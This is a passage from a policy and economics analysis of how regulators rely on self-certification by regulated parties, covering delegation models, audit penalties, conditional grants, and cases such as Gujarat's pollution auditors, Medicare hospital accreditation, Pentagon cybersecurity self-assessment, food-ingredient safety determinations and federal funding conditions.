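| Lets the maker decide | b² | 0.010 | 0.123 |
| Asks the maker, then decides | 1/48 + b², if b is below 1/4 | 0.031 | 0.083 (learns nothing) |
| Decides uninformed | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
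| Lets the maker decide below a ceiling | b² − 4b³/3, if b is below 1/2 | 0.009 | 0.065 |
| Tests every crane | c, the cost of a test | c | c |

The last two rows matter because few real regulators must choose between total trust and total ignorance. A ceiling restrains the maker's bias when its crane is strong, as Ball and Gao (2024) explain for a wider class of limits. The best ceiling is 1 − b, which rates the strongest crane too low by b, the same amount by which makers of weaker cranes rate theirs too high. With a ceiling, some delegation is better than none until the bias reaches 0.5, well above the limit of 0.29 without one. CIPA's federal minimum for filtering limits school boards in a similar way.

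Testing gives the regulator the right answer at a cost of c. When the bias is one tonne, a test is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.009, and this threshold is seven times as high when the bias is 3.5 tonnes.

The regulator may not know a developer's bias, b, which may differ between developers. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that a decision-maker who dislikes large errors strongly enough does best to give everyone the same discretion, rather than offer several sets of terms and see who picks which.

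### Review by someone who knows no more

Delegation beats advice in this model only if the regulator does not overrule the maker. Krishna and Morgan note that Dessein, who compared the two in 2002, assumed the regulator could commit to this. Without that commitment, a regulator that knew of the one-tonne bias would change a rating of 15 to 14. The maker would expect this and ask for 16, and the two would end up with the vague advice described above, at three times the loss under delegation.

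That gives CIPA's ban on federal review of school boards' decisions a rationale unrelated to local values. But the rationale holds only if the reviewer knows nothing beyond what the expert has said. The last row of the table covers a reviewer with independent test results.

Many safety determinations are also simpler than a crane rating, because the answer is yes or no. *Accept or Reject* analyses such decisions and finds that if the decision-maker has no information of its own but finds the expert's advice worth following, the outcome is the same as if the expert had decided, and more bad projects get through when the expert is more biased. An official who approves whatever the company recommends adds nothing, which is a practical argument for the courts' hostility to rubber-stamping.

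### Rare, very large and external harms

The crane example assumes that rating a crane one tonne too high is no worse than rating it one tonne too low. That kind of assumption is doubtful for a crane and clearly false for a reactor or a vaccine.

Suppose that an overrating costs k times as much as an underrating of the same size. Delegation now costs k × b². A regulator that decides for itself can protect the public by choosing a lower rating. Its best choice is 1/(1 + √k), which leaves a loss of k/[3(1 + √k)²]. Setting the two losses equal gives the largest bias at which delegation still pays:

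b = 1/[√3 × (1 + √k)].

This is the familiar 0.29 when k is 1, but it falls to 0.14 when k is 9 and to 0.05, or about half a tonne, when k is 100. The maker with a one-tonne bias was clearly the better judge before, but when k is 100 it causes a loss of 1.0, compared with 0.28 if the regulator rates every crane at a very cautious 10.9 tonnes. Adding a ceiling to delegation doesn't help here, because the best ceiling is also 10.9 tonnes and even the maker of the weakest crane wants 11, so every maker would choose the ceiling.

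Rating every crane at 10.9 tonnes is also a poor outcome, because most of them could safely lift far more. The gain comes from testing, which is now worth buying at any cost up to 0.28, about thirty times the limit in the symmetric case.

This calculation holds the maker's bias, b, fixed. If a collapse would also ruin the maker, the maker would want a lower rating and b would shrink. Harm to outsiders makes b larger if the maker doesn't pay for all of it. Suppose the profit from each extra tonne is constant, the harm grows with the square of the overload, and a maker that paid for all the harm would stop half a tonne above the point where harm begins. A maker that paid for half the harm would stop one tonne above that point, and one that paid for a tenth would stop five tonnes above it, which is a bias of 4.5 tonnes. When harms are very large, companies tend towards the last case whatever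 the law says about liability, because a firm worth $1 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage.

Rare harms also weaken the reason for trusting the maker, which is that it knows more than the regulator. The model assumes that the maker knows θ exactly. If the maker's estimate has an average squared error of σ², the expected loss from delegation is b² + σ², even when errors in both directions are equally bad. A maker that knew no more than the regulator would choose 15 tonnes plus its bias, which is worse than the regulator's guess. Companies know a great deal about failures that happen every week, but they may know little about one that has never happened. The regulator also has no accidents from which to learn how biased the companies are.

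### Testing a few and penalising the rest

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory between models in which an informed party can say anything and models in which it can stay silent but not lie. A signed certification falls between the two, because the signer can lie but may be penalised if the regulator tests a sample of cranes and finds an overstatement.

Suppose the maker's expected penalty rises by F for each unit of overstatement. The maker then minimises (y − θ − b)² + F(y − θ), so it chooses y = θ + b − F/2. If b is 0.35 and F is 0.3, the effective bias falls to 0.2 and, with symmetric losses again, the regulator's loss falls to 0.04. If each test costs 0.05 and the regulator tests one crane in ten, its loss and testing costs total 0.045, which is less than the total from testing every crane or from setting the best ceiling.

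Rewards can also change an expert's behaviour. Krishna and Morgan studied a principal that can pay an expert but can't fine it. They found that the principal can always use payments to align the expert fully with its own interests, but that a contract that does this is never the best one.

If one case in ten is tested, the penalty for a maker that is caught has to be ten times F, and the maker has to believe it will have to pay.

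### When losing a grant is a real threat

Anyone offered conditional funding can refuse it, take it and comply, or take it and cheat. Let G be the grant and C the cost of complying. Let p be the chance that the government detects cheating, q the chance that it then imposes the penalty, and s the share of the grant lost to the penalty. Refusing yields nothing, complying yields G − C, and cheating yields G − p × q × s × G on average.

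So complying is better than cheating only if C is less than p × q × s × G, and better than refusing only if C is less than G.

In a hypothetical example, a school gets $100,000 a year in E-rate discounts, and a filter with someone to run it costs $10,000. Auditors catch one cheating school in ten each year, and the government makes half of those repay the year's discount, so the penalty multiple s is 1. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × $100,000, or $5,000. This is less than the cost of the filter, so a school that cares only about money will cheat. Treble damages under the False Claims Act could raise s to 3. The expected penalty would then be $15,000, and the school would buy the filter.

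A smaller school has the same $10,000 cost but only $8,000 in discounts. If it is honest, it will turn the money down, and its pupils will use an unfiltered connection. Treble damages can't change that, because a school that takes no money has nothing to repay. If it is willing to lie, it will take the money without installing the filter, and even with treble damages it will keep $6,800 on average. A penalty harsh enough to stop it from cheating would make it refuse the money rather than comply. Only a larger grant or a cheaper requirement would get the filter installed.

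This limit matters more when a condition covers more than how recipients spend the money, because C then need not be related to G. The drinking age that Congress attached to highway funds is one such condition.

### Why the recipient may not believe the threat

The weakest number in the school example is probably q. If an auditor finds a school without a filter, the agency can take away the discount, but pupils who have done nothing wrong may then lose their internet connection. If the agency considers only this school, it will often prefer to forgive. The school can predict this, so the threat does little to deter it even when detection is certain.

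Raising the penalty can make this worse. The Senate bill of January 1999 would have required schools to repay all past assistance, so s would be 10 for a school in its tenth year of equal discounts. If officials thought that too harsh and imposed it on only 4% of the schools they caught, the expected penalty would be $4,000, less than under the milder rule.

Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, lists the usual explanations for why federal agencies rarely cut off grants to states and local governments: first harm to beneficiaries, then respect for states, agencies' lack of will or staff, and politics. She thinks agencies should threaten cut-offs more often. A cut-off can push the offender to comply, which helps the same beneficiaries later, and it can show other recipients that the agency is serious.

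Her second point is that cutting off one school can influence others. If the cutoff does $100,000 of harm, but news of it persuades twenty other schools to run filters worth $8,000 per school to their pupils, the net benefit is $60,000. The other schools must hear about the cutoff and expect the same treatment, and that expectation can change with the administration. Hills (2026), in *Ending the “Woke” Wars*, describes presidents from Nixon to Trump using vaguely defined powers over federal revenue to impose civil-rights demands. A recipient facing a vague condition may do more than the law requires, or may gamble that the next administration will drop the condition.

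Another way to raise q is to make the penalty less drastic. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, count Ayres and Braithwaite's "regulatory pyramid" among the best-known advice to enforcers. In Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 version, a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only if the company resists, first to a warning letter, then to a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of its licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argues that regulators can use gentler methods when they have more severe penalties available, provided they also have milder ones. With this approach, the agency cuts off funding only to recipients that have resisted every other measure, which makes the cut-off easier to defend.

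Graduated sanctions can raise a low q, the chance that a school is penalized once caught, but they do little to raise a low p, the chance that it is caught. For the school without a filter, the first step might be a warning and a guaranteed return visit, followed by a $12,000 fine that the agency imposes nine times in ten. The school then expects to lose $10,800 by holding out, so it buys the $10,000 filter. But it has no reason to buy one before the warning arrives. If auditors catch one cheating school in ten each year, about 59% will still be uncaught after five years.

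Ayres and Braithwaite would object that many people obey the law because it is the law, and that treating them as cheats destroys their goodwill. Braithwaite had met nursing home managers who made expensive improvements with no real threat of punishment. His fieldwork established that such managers exist, but not how common they are. Among schools, a gentle first step loses little if nine in ten would install the filter anyway, but if only one in ten would, most of the money buys nothing until an auditor arrives.

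Formal models cannot determine that proportion or the size of an expert's bias. To estimate the bias, someone has to repeat a sample of the expert's findings independently and compare the results. The chance of detection is also hard to estimate, because it is the number of cheats caught divided by the total number of cheats, and Pasachoff notes that the extent of noncompliance with grant conditions is unknown. An agency that audited recipients at random and checked them properly would learn the chance of detection from the share of recipients it audited, and the extent of noncompliance from the share of those that failed.

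## Experiments and repeat inspections that tested private findings

Governments seldom have anyone independently repeat private findings. But in 2009, the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let four economists re-check the work of the state's private environmental auditors. It also let them change the rules for about half the plants to see whether the auditors became more honest.

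### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual rules, the plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. Each pollutant has a numerical limit. An auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. Before the trial, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

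In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to a new set of rules. The other 240 stayed under the existing rules.

Under the new rules a plant could no longer pick its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid it 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever it reported. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average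 at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported roughly 16% of readings as over the limit, but the back-checks found about 44%. The gap was widest for suspended particles, the dust and soot from boilers, where auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit and the back-checkers found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks, a pattern that would be expected if auditors chose numbers to pass plants without attracting attention.

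Under the old rules, about 29 of every 100 readings were falsely compliant. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to five or six. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues compared each of those firms with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new rules, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from more honest auditors volunteering for the better-paid work.

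Temporary clean-ups by plants can't explain much of the original gap between audits and back-checks. Auditors came by appointment and back-checkers did not, so a plant could have run its pollution controls on audit day and switched them off afterwards. The auditor's report would then have been accurate, even though the back-check disagreed with it. But audits under the new rules were also by appointment, and the gap there almost disappeared. Plants facing an honest auditor also had more reason to clean up for the audit than plants that could hire a lenient one.

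Pollution also fell, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Much of that estimate comes from a few very dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

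Honest audits made detection more likely for every violator, but only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because only they had a serious penalty to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% when they found more than ten times the limit.

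Every plant under the new rules got all four changes together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Two comparisons give some clues. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. A higher flat fee, for example, leaves a plant free to shop for a lenient auditor, who can hand part of the fee back.

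The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 and produced $7,300 in benefits per plant, but they warn that the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. The trial lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors if they stayed in the job longer.

### Accredited hospitals

Medicare, the US federal health programme for older and disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions on matters such as infection control and fire safety. A hospital can show that it meets them by passing a state inspection or by paying a private accreditor for a survey. If the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has approved the accreditor, a hospital that passes the survey gains deemed status and Medicare will pay it. In 2003 over 80% of hospitals used accreditation by the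 Joint Commission to show that they met most of the conditions, according to *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

CMS tests the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals after the private survey. The second visit is supposed to happen within 60 days, according to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*. These validation surveys are the closest American equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, although they cover a whole hospital rather than a single chimney.

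GAO's *Medicare* (2004) found that the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, had missed deficiencies at most of the hospitals where state inspectors found them. In a sample of 500 hospitals, it missed deficiencies at 123, according to *‘Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,’ expert says*. These deficiencies included poor infection control and failures to protect patients and staff from fire. AAPC's *Expect JCAHO survey results to weigh heavier* gives the same result as 78% of the hospitals that the states found deficient, which implies about 157 deficient hospitals in all.

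Dennis O'Leary, the Joint Commission's president, replied that the hospitals in the study had complied with 98% of Medicare's requirements, as American Medical News (2004) reported. He was right about the number, but it measures the hospitals' overall compliance, whereas the 78% is the share of deficient hospitals that the accreditor missed. One serious failing is enough to make a hospital deficient, even if it meets every other requirement. Overall compliance could therefore have been 98% even if the accreditor had missed every deficient hospital.

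His better point was that the surveys predated the Joint Commission's new accreditation process, which began in 2004, so GAO's figures don't measure how well that process worked.

A fire door that worked during the first survey in March may be broken by the second in May, so a fault found in the second survey isn't necessarily one the accreditor missed. CMS had tried to allow for this by considering whether each problem was likely to have existed at the first survey, but this required judgement, and some of those judgements must have been wrong.

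State inspectors may also be stricter, or just different. If two equally good inspectors visit the same hospitals and each has an even chance of spotting any serious problem, each will miss half of what the other finds. So a high miss rate doesn't prove that state inspectors are better than private ones. The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General found both the Joint Commission and the state agencies "only minimally accountable" for how they reviewed hospitals.

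If the state and the Joint Commission inspect independently, the share of the state's real findings that the Joint Commission also made is an estimate of the Joint Commission's chance of catching a real problem. It caught about 34 of the 157 hospitals the state found deficient, or 22%. Its true rate was higher if some of the state's findings were mistaken or concerned problems that arose after the accreditor left. But for it to have caught even half of the genuine cases, about 89 of the 157 would have had to be false alarms or new problems. If the hospitals were sampled at random, sampling error would move the 78% miss rate by only six or seven points in either direction.

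CMS publishes a "disparity rate", the percentage of private surveys that missed a serious problem state inspectors then found. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that criticised the accreditors in comments to CMS, cited later agency data with a disparity rate of 46% for hospitals. The comparable figure from GAO's sample is 25% (123 of 500), not 78%. The increase doesn't prove that accreditors got worse, because the way CMS chose and inspected the hospitals could account for part of it. The rate also changes from year to year. It fell by 5% in the report on fiscal 2019, according to Health Facilities Management's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022*.

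To avoid the timing problem, state inspectors in that pilot watch the accreditor's survey instead of repeating it weeks later, so both see the hospital on the same day. But an accreditor who knows that an inspector is watching will probably be more careful than usual. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, knew that back-checks were possible but not which readings would be checked.

Until recently, validation surveys had little effect on the Joint Commission, even when they went badly. The 1965 Medicare Act itself gave the organisation its special status, which limited CMS's power over it. Congress ended that status in 2008, and the Joint Commission now needs CMS's approval like any other accreditor. The information is still slow to arrive, and CMS sent state agencies its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) in September 2025, about three years after the fiscal year it covers.

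In June 2026 CMS tightened the rules for accreditors, which oversee more than 9,000 providers and suppliers (CMS, 2026). CMS was concerned that accreditors were selling advice to the hospitals they judged, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*. It was also concerned that some providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare had removed them. The rule restricts some of this consulting and strengthens the validation requirements, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations*. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors, and the rule doesn't take effect until June 2027. CMS expects it to cost about $2.6 million a year, according to GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*. That is less than $300 per provider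 or supplier, which is cheap if the rule improves the surveys at all.

### Defence contractors

The US Defense Department relies much more heavily on self-certification. A contractor that handles sensitive but unclassified military information, such as engineering drawings, must protect it with 110 security controls from a federal standard. The contractor scores itself, starting with 110 points and subtracting up to five for each missing control, and reports the score to the department. Government assessors can check the score later, but they visit only some contractors.

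In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined the networks of a small group of contractors and reported that they had not consistently applied the required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. The group was far too small to estimate an error rate for the whole industry.

A November 2026 case suggests that a bad self-assessment can go uncorrected for years. The spacesuit maker ILC Dover and its sister company ILC Astrospace paid $13 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act. According to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies knowingly billed for work without meeting the cybersecurity terms of their contracts. It also alleged that they submitted inaccurate assessments and, for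 much of that time, had no proper plan describing how they secured their systems. The government did not point to any break-in.

The companies settled these allegations, so no court tested them. Prosecutors also pick cases that look bad, so the settlements can't be used to estimate how many other contractors have overstated their scores. Timing explains less here than it did for the hospitals, because a network can change in a week, but that hardly accounts for a security plan missing for several years. Differences in strictness could matter more, since a contractor may honestly credit itself with a control that an assessor would call incomplete.

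In response, the department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to make contractors pass an outside assessment before they could win certain contracts. A 2021 revision cut the programme from five levels to three and let many more companies assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Outside certification for Level 2, the middle level, was due to begin a year later, on 10 November 2026. A company that fell short on some controls could receive a conditional certificate but would have to meet those controls within 180 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

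On 13 July 2026, four months before the start date, the department suspended the outside assessments. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported that small suppliers had complained that high costs and long waits were driving them out of military work. On 3 September the department told its contracting officers to remove the third-party requirement from existing contracts and open bids, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing the programme had proposed short- and medium-term changes by late October. The pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Suppliers therefore still assess themselves,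 with some government-led checks.

The complaints about waiting times are easy to believe. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only around 100 approved assessors in May 2026. The department had expected more than 70,000 companies to need one. If each assessor assessed one company a week, the first round would take over thirteen years.

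The complaints about cost are harder to judge. When it announced the pause, the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small firm that needs outside certification and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, about two thirds of the cost is for work that self-certification already requires, and dropping the outside assessor should save the remaining third. A contractor that saves much more probably did not intend to install all the controls, which the assessor would have discovered.

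Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made a different criticism. She said that compliance is a check at one moment and "doesn't equal security". She is right that a company can pass every item and still lose its files. But her objection also applies to self-assessment, which uses the same list with nobody to confirm the answers.

Some large contractors may keep requiring outside checks anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports on a summer 2026 survey of defence suppliers by Redspin, a company that sells these assessments. Only 23% of the prime contractors, which deal directly with the department, said they were relaxing the certification requirement for their subcontractors, and 40% hadn't decided. Redspin has an interest in that result, but prime contractors do have good reason to want more than a supplier's signature,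 because a careless supplier could lose their data.

### Food ingredients

Companies can sell some food ingredients throughout the United States based on their own determination that the ingredients are safe. A 1958 law requires Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for new food additives, but exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Congress presumably meant the exemption for ingredients like salt and vinegar. The FDA has let companies decide whether a new ingredient qualifies, and they don't have to tell the agency when they do.

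Many companies voluntarily notify the FDA of their safety determinations. In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe*, Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013) examined who made the determinations in 451 of these notices from 1997 to 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22.4% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13.3%. Expert panels made the other 64.3%, but the manufacturer or its consultant picked the panel, so in every case someone with an interest in selling the ingredient chose who would judge its safety.

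This study examined who made the safety decisions, and nobody re-tested the ingredients, so it gives no error rate to compare with those for Gujarat's auditors or the Joint Commission. A company scientist may be right that a new fibre is harmless, and often knows the substance better than anyone at the FDA. The sample omits every ingredient whose maker never sent a notice. Those ingredients could be less safe, since a company with a weak case has more reason not to notify the FDA, but they could also include many ordinary ingredients that no one thought worth the paperwork.

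When a company voluntarily notifies the FDA of its safety determination, the agency reviews the company's evidence and may say that it has no questions, but it doesn't normally repeat the safety studies. If the agency raises doubts, the company can ask it to stop the review, and the law doesn't require the company to give up its determination.

Reform has focused on ending the secrecy. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore a rule that would stop manufacturers from determining that their own ingredients are safe without notifying the agency. That September, the federal regulatory agenda listed a proposal to make the notices mandatory. Mandatory notice would give the FDA a complete list of ingredients from which to draw a sample, but manufacturers would still choose the experts.

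### Choosing, paying and checking again

The four systems differ mainly in how much control the regulated party has over the person who judges it.

| System | Who chooses the judge | Who pays | Who checks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central pool | Independent engineers, for a fifth of readings |
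| Medicare accreditation | The hospital | The hospital | State inspectors, for a sample of hospitals |
| Defence self-assessment | The contractor judges itself | The contractor | Government assessors, for selected contractors |
| CMMC outside certification (paused) | The contractor, from an approved list | The contractor | The department and the programme's accreditation body oversee assessors |
| Food ingredients | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FDA reads voluntary notices |

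CMMC's outside assessments look a lot like audits under Gujarat's old rules. The contractor would pick an assessor from the approved list and pay its fee, so an assessor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Bringing in a third party may still help, because an outside assessor who could lose its certificate is less committed to a good score than the contractor's own staff. But auditors in Gujarat could also lose their certificates, and they still passed plants that were breaking the law. The trial's control group already had outside certification, so the trial does not show that adding it helps.

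The Medicare record casts doubt on whether re-checks are enough when the hospital keeps control of the other two choices. State inspectors have checked accreditors' work for decades, yet the disparity rate was still 46% in the data that the National Center for Health Research cited. One likely reason is that accreditors faced little penalty for missing a deficiency, at least while Congress protected the Joint Commission's status. In Gujarat, an auditor whose readings didn't match the back-checks earned less on the next audit. Hospitals and textile plants differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle much, but it is consistent with the jump in reported pollution when auditors began to be paid for accuracy.

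The effect of payment is the hardest to isolate because none of these studies changed only who paid the auditor. Central payment probably matters mostly because it comes with central assignment. If a plant can't dismiss its auditor, it gains little from paying the auditor directly, except perhaps the chance to pay late or offer something extra.

Randomly assigning a new assessor each year would waste much of the time assessors spend learning about a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this is a problem. Random assignment also requires enough competent assessors to draw from, which CMMC did not have.

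Sample re-checks are the easiest part to add to an existing system, and a small sample is enough to measure how often the private findings are wrong. If the Defense Department drew 400 self-assessments at random and had its own staff score the same networks within a few weeks, it would know the share of false scores to within about five percentage points, however many thousands of contractors there are. A sample that small would be much less useful for deterring contractors from inflating their scores.

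## What happened when governments withheld funds

If a funding penalty deters everyone, the government never has to impose it. An agency that has never cut off a recipient may therefore have deterred every violation, or its recipients may have learned that they can ignore the rules, so the number of penalties isn't enough to determine whether the threat works. Better evidence comes from comparing compliance among recipients that had more or less to lose, or before and after a legislature added or removed a penalty.

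### Southern schools in 1966

The most careful study of this kind concerns school desegregation in the American South. The Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but ten years later the average southern district still had fewer than 1% of its black pupils in schools with any white pupils. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred racial discrimination in programmes that received federal money. A year later Congress created large "Title I" grants for districts with poor children, which gave schools much more federal money to lose if they discriminated. In 1966 these grants averaged $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17% of what a southern district had been spending.

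Desegregation rose sharply between 1964 and 1966, but the Voting Rights Act and a greater threat of lawsuits arrived in the same years. Districts with large grants were also poorer than the rest. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) addressed both problems by using the grant formula. A district's grant was its number of poor children multiplied by half its state's previous spending per pupil, so two equally poor districts in different states could expect different amounts.

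Suppose the formula pays $1,000 per poor child in one state and $700 in another, and each state has a district where half the children are poor and a neighbouring district where a fifth are. The grants come to $500 and $200 per pupil in the first state, and $350 and $140 in the second. The poorer district has $300 more per pupil to lose than its neighbour in the first state, but $210 more in the second. If the money affects compliance, the poorer district should be more willing to comply, relative to its neighbour, in the first state than in the second. Anything that affects all poor districts equally, or all districts in one state equally, cancels out in this comparison.

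The method fails if something other than the grants made the gap in desegregation between poor and rich districts vary with state spending. Alabama could have caused this problem, because Governor George Wallace offered to replace the money that districts lost by defying the federal government, but leaving Alabama out barely changed the results. The researchers also checked 1964, before the grants existed, and found that districts due to receive larger grants had not already desegregated more.

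Across 916 districts, each additional $100 per pupil in grant money made a district 8.4 percentage points less likely to have only token desegregation, which the study defined as fewer than 2% of black pupils in desegregated schools. These districts moved to between 2% and 6%, which was roughly enough to satisfy that year's federal guidelines and get the money. Above 6%, the size of the grant made no detectable difference.

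At that rate the average district would have needed $1,200 per pupil to give up tokenism, or 72% of average spending per pupil in the South. This is a rough linear extrapolation far beyond the grants most districts could get, but it suggests how much money white school boards would forgo to keep their schools segregated. Cascio and colleagues attribute about 36% of the move away from tokenism between 1964 and 1966 to the grants. Larger grants also seem to have led more districts to put black and white teachers in the same schools, though that estimate is less certain.

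The government carried out its threat, and by 1966 it had deferred or ended funding for more than 20% of districts. In South Carolina, where the records allow a closer check, every district that met the guidelines got its money on time, and the government deferred money for about 28% of those that appeared to fall short. A defiant board was therefore likely to be paid anyway, but it was risking all its federal funds. The study measures how districts responded to the size of that risk, but it can't separate the fear of a penalty from the effect of seeing a neighbouring district penalised.

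A school district under a court's desegregation order automatically qualified for federal money, and some boards took advantage of this. A federal appeals court complained in December 1966 that many of the schools seeking refuge in the courts "had not moved an inch toward desegregation". In the median district under a court order, 2.5% of black pupils attended desegregated schools, compared with 5.6% in the median district without one.

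Each additional $100 per pupil in grants reduced a district's chance of coming under court order by 6.6 percentage points in 1966 and by about 10 points in 1970. Cascio and colleagues estimate that without the grants, nearly 28% of the districts not already under court order in 1964 would have needed one to achieve the same move away from tokenism, compared with an actual figure of under 10%.

The courts later did far more to integrate schools than the grants had. From 1968 the Supreme Court required districts to dismantle their dual school systems, and in 1971 it approved busing. Districts that had stood to lose more grant money in 1966 were no more integrated in 1968 or afterwards. The Nixon administration stopped enforcing the funding penalty in 1969, so nobody can say what stricter funding conditions would have done in the 1970s. But the early guidelines helped the courts, because judges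 used them as a common standard for their orders.

### Motorcycle helmets

In 1967 the federal government told states to require helmets for all motorcyclists or risk losing up to 10% of their federal highway money. No state had such a law in 1966. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) describes how the states responded.

| Year | States requiring helmets for all riders | Federal pressure |
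|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 0 | None yet |
| 1967 | 22 | Threat to withhold highway money |
| 1968 | 36 | Same |
| 1975 | 47 | The government prepares to penalise the last three states |
| 1980 | 19 | None since 1976 |
| 1992 to 1996 | 25 | New grants and penalties from 1991, repealed in 1995 |

For eight years, the federal government got states to Require motorcycle helmets by threatening to withhold highway money, without actually withholding any. In 1975, the Secretary of Transportation prepared to withhold money from California, Illinois and Utah. Congress responded in 1976 by taking away his power to do so, according to GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices. By 1980, 27 states had repealed their helmet laws or limited them to young riders.

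The repeals are better evidence than the adoptions that the penalty affected state law. Some states would probably have passed helmet laws in the late 1960s anyway, because Congress was not the only one worried about road deaths. But more than half of the states repealed their laws soon after the penalty ended, which is hard to explain unless the penalty had been keeping those laws in place.

Congress tried again in 1991, offering grants to states that had both helmet and seat-belt laws and penalizing those that did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* (2008) concludes that both rounds of federal pressure were effective in getting states to adopt helmet laws. The counts of state laws support this much better for the first round than for the second. Of the six states that adopted helmet laws between 1989 and 1992, four did so by 1990, before Congress acted, and no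 state added one in the four years after 1992. The second round may have done more to prevent repeals than to prompt new laws. No state repealed its law in those four years, but after Congress withdrew the pressure in 1995, Arkansas and Texas weakened their laws in 1997, Kentucky in 1998 and Louisiana in 1999.

The laws did affect riders. Observed helmet use was 97% in both Arkansas and Texas before the 1997 changes, and by May 1998 it had fallen to 52% in Arkansas and 66% in Texas. From 1996 to 1998, deaths among motorcycle operators rose by 31% in Texas, from 101 to 132, and by 21% in Arkansas, from 19 to 23. The Arkansas increase is small enough that it could easily be chance. Preusser and colleagues also cite a 1991 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found that most states had death rates 20% to 40% lower while they required helmets for everyone.

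### The drinking age

The 1984 law behind South Dakota v. Dole threatened to withhold funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Before it passed, many states had ignored government incentives to raise the drinking age, according to *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*. Others had raised it without a penalty. *What Caused the Decrease?*, a history of youth drink-driving, counts 14 states with a drinking age of 21 in 1982, and Lipford (1984), in *National Minimum Drinking Age*, counts 23 in October 1984.

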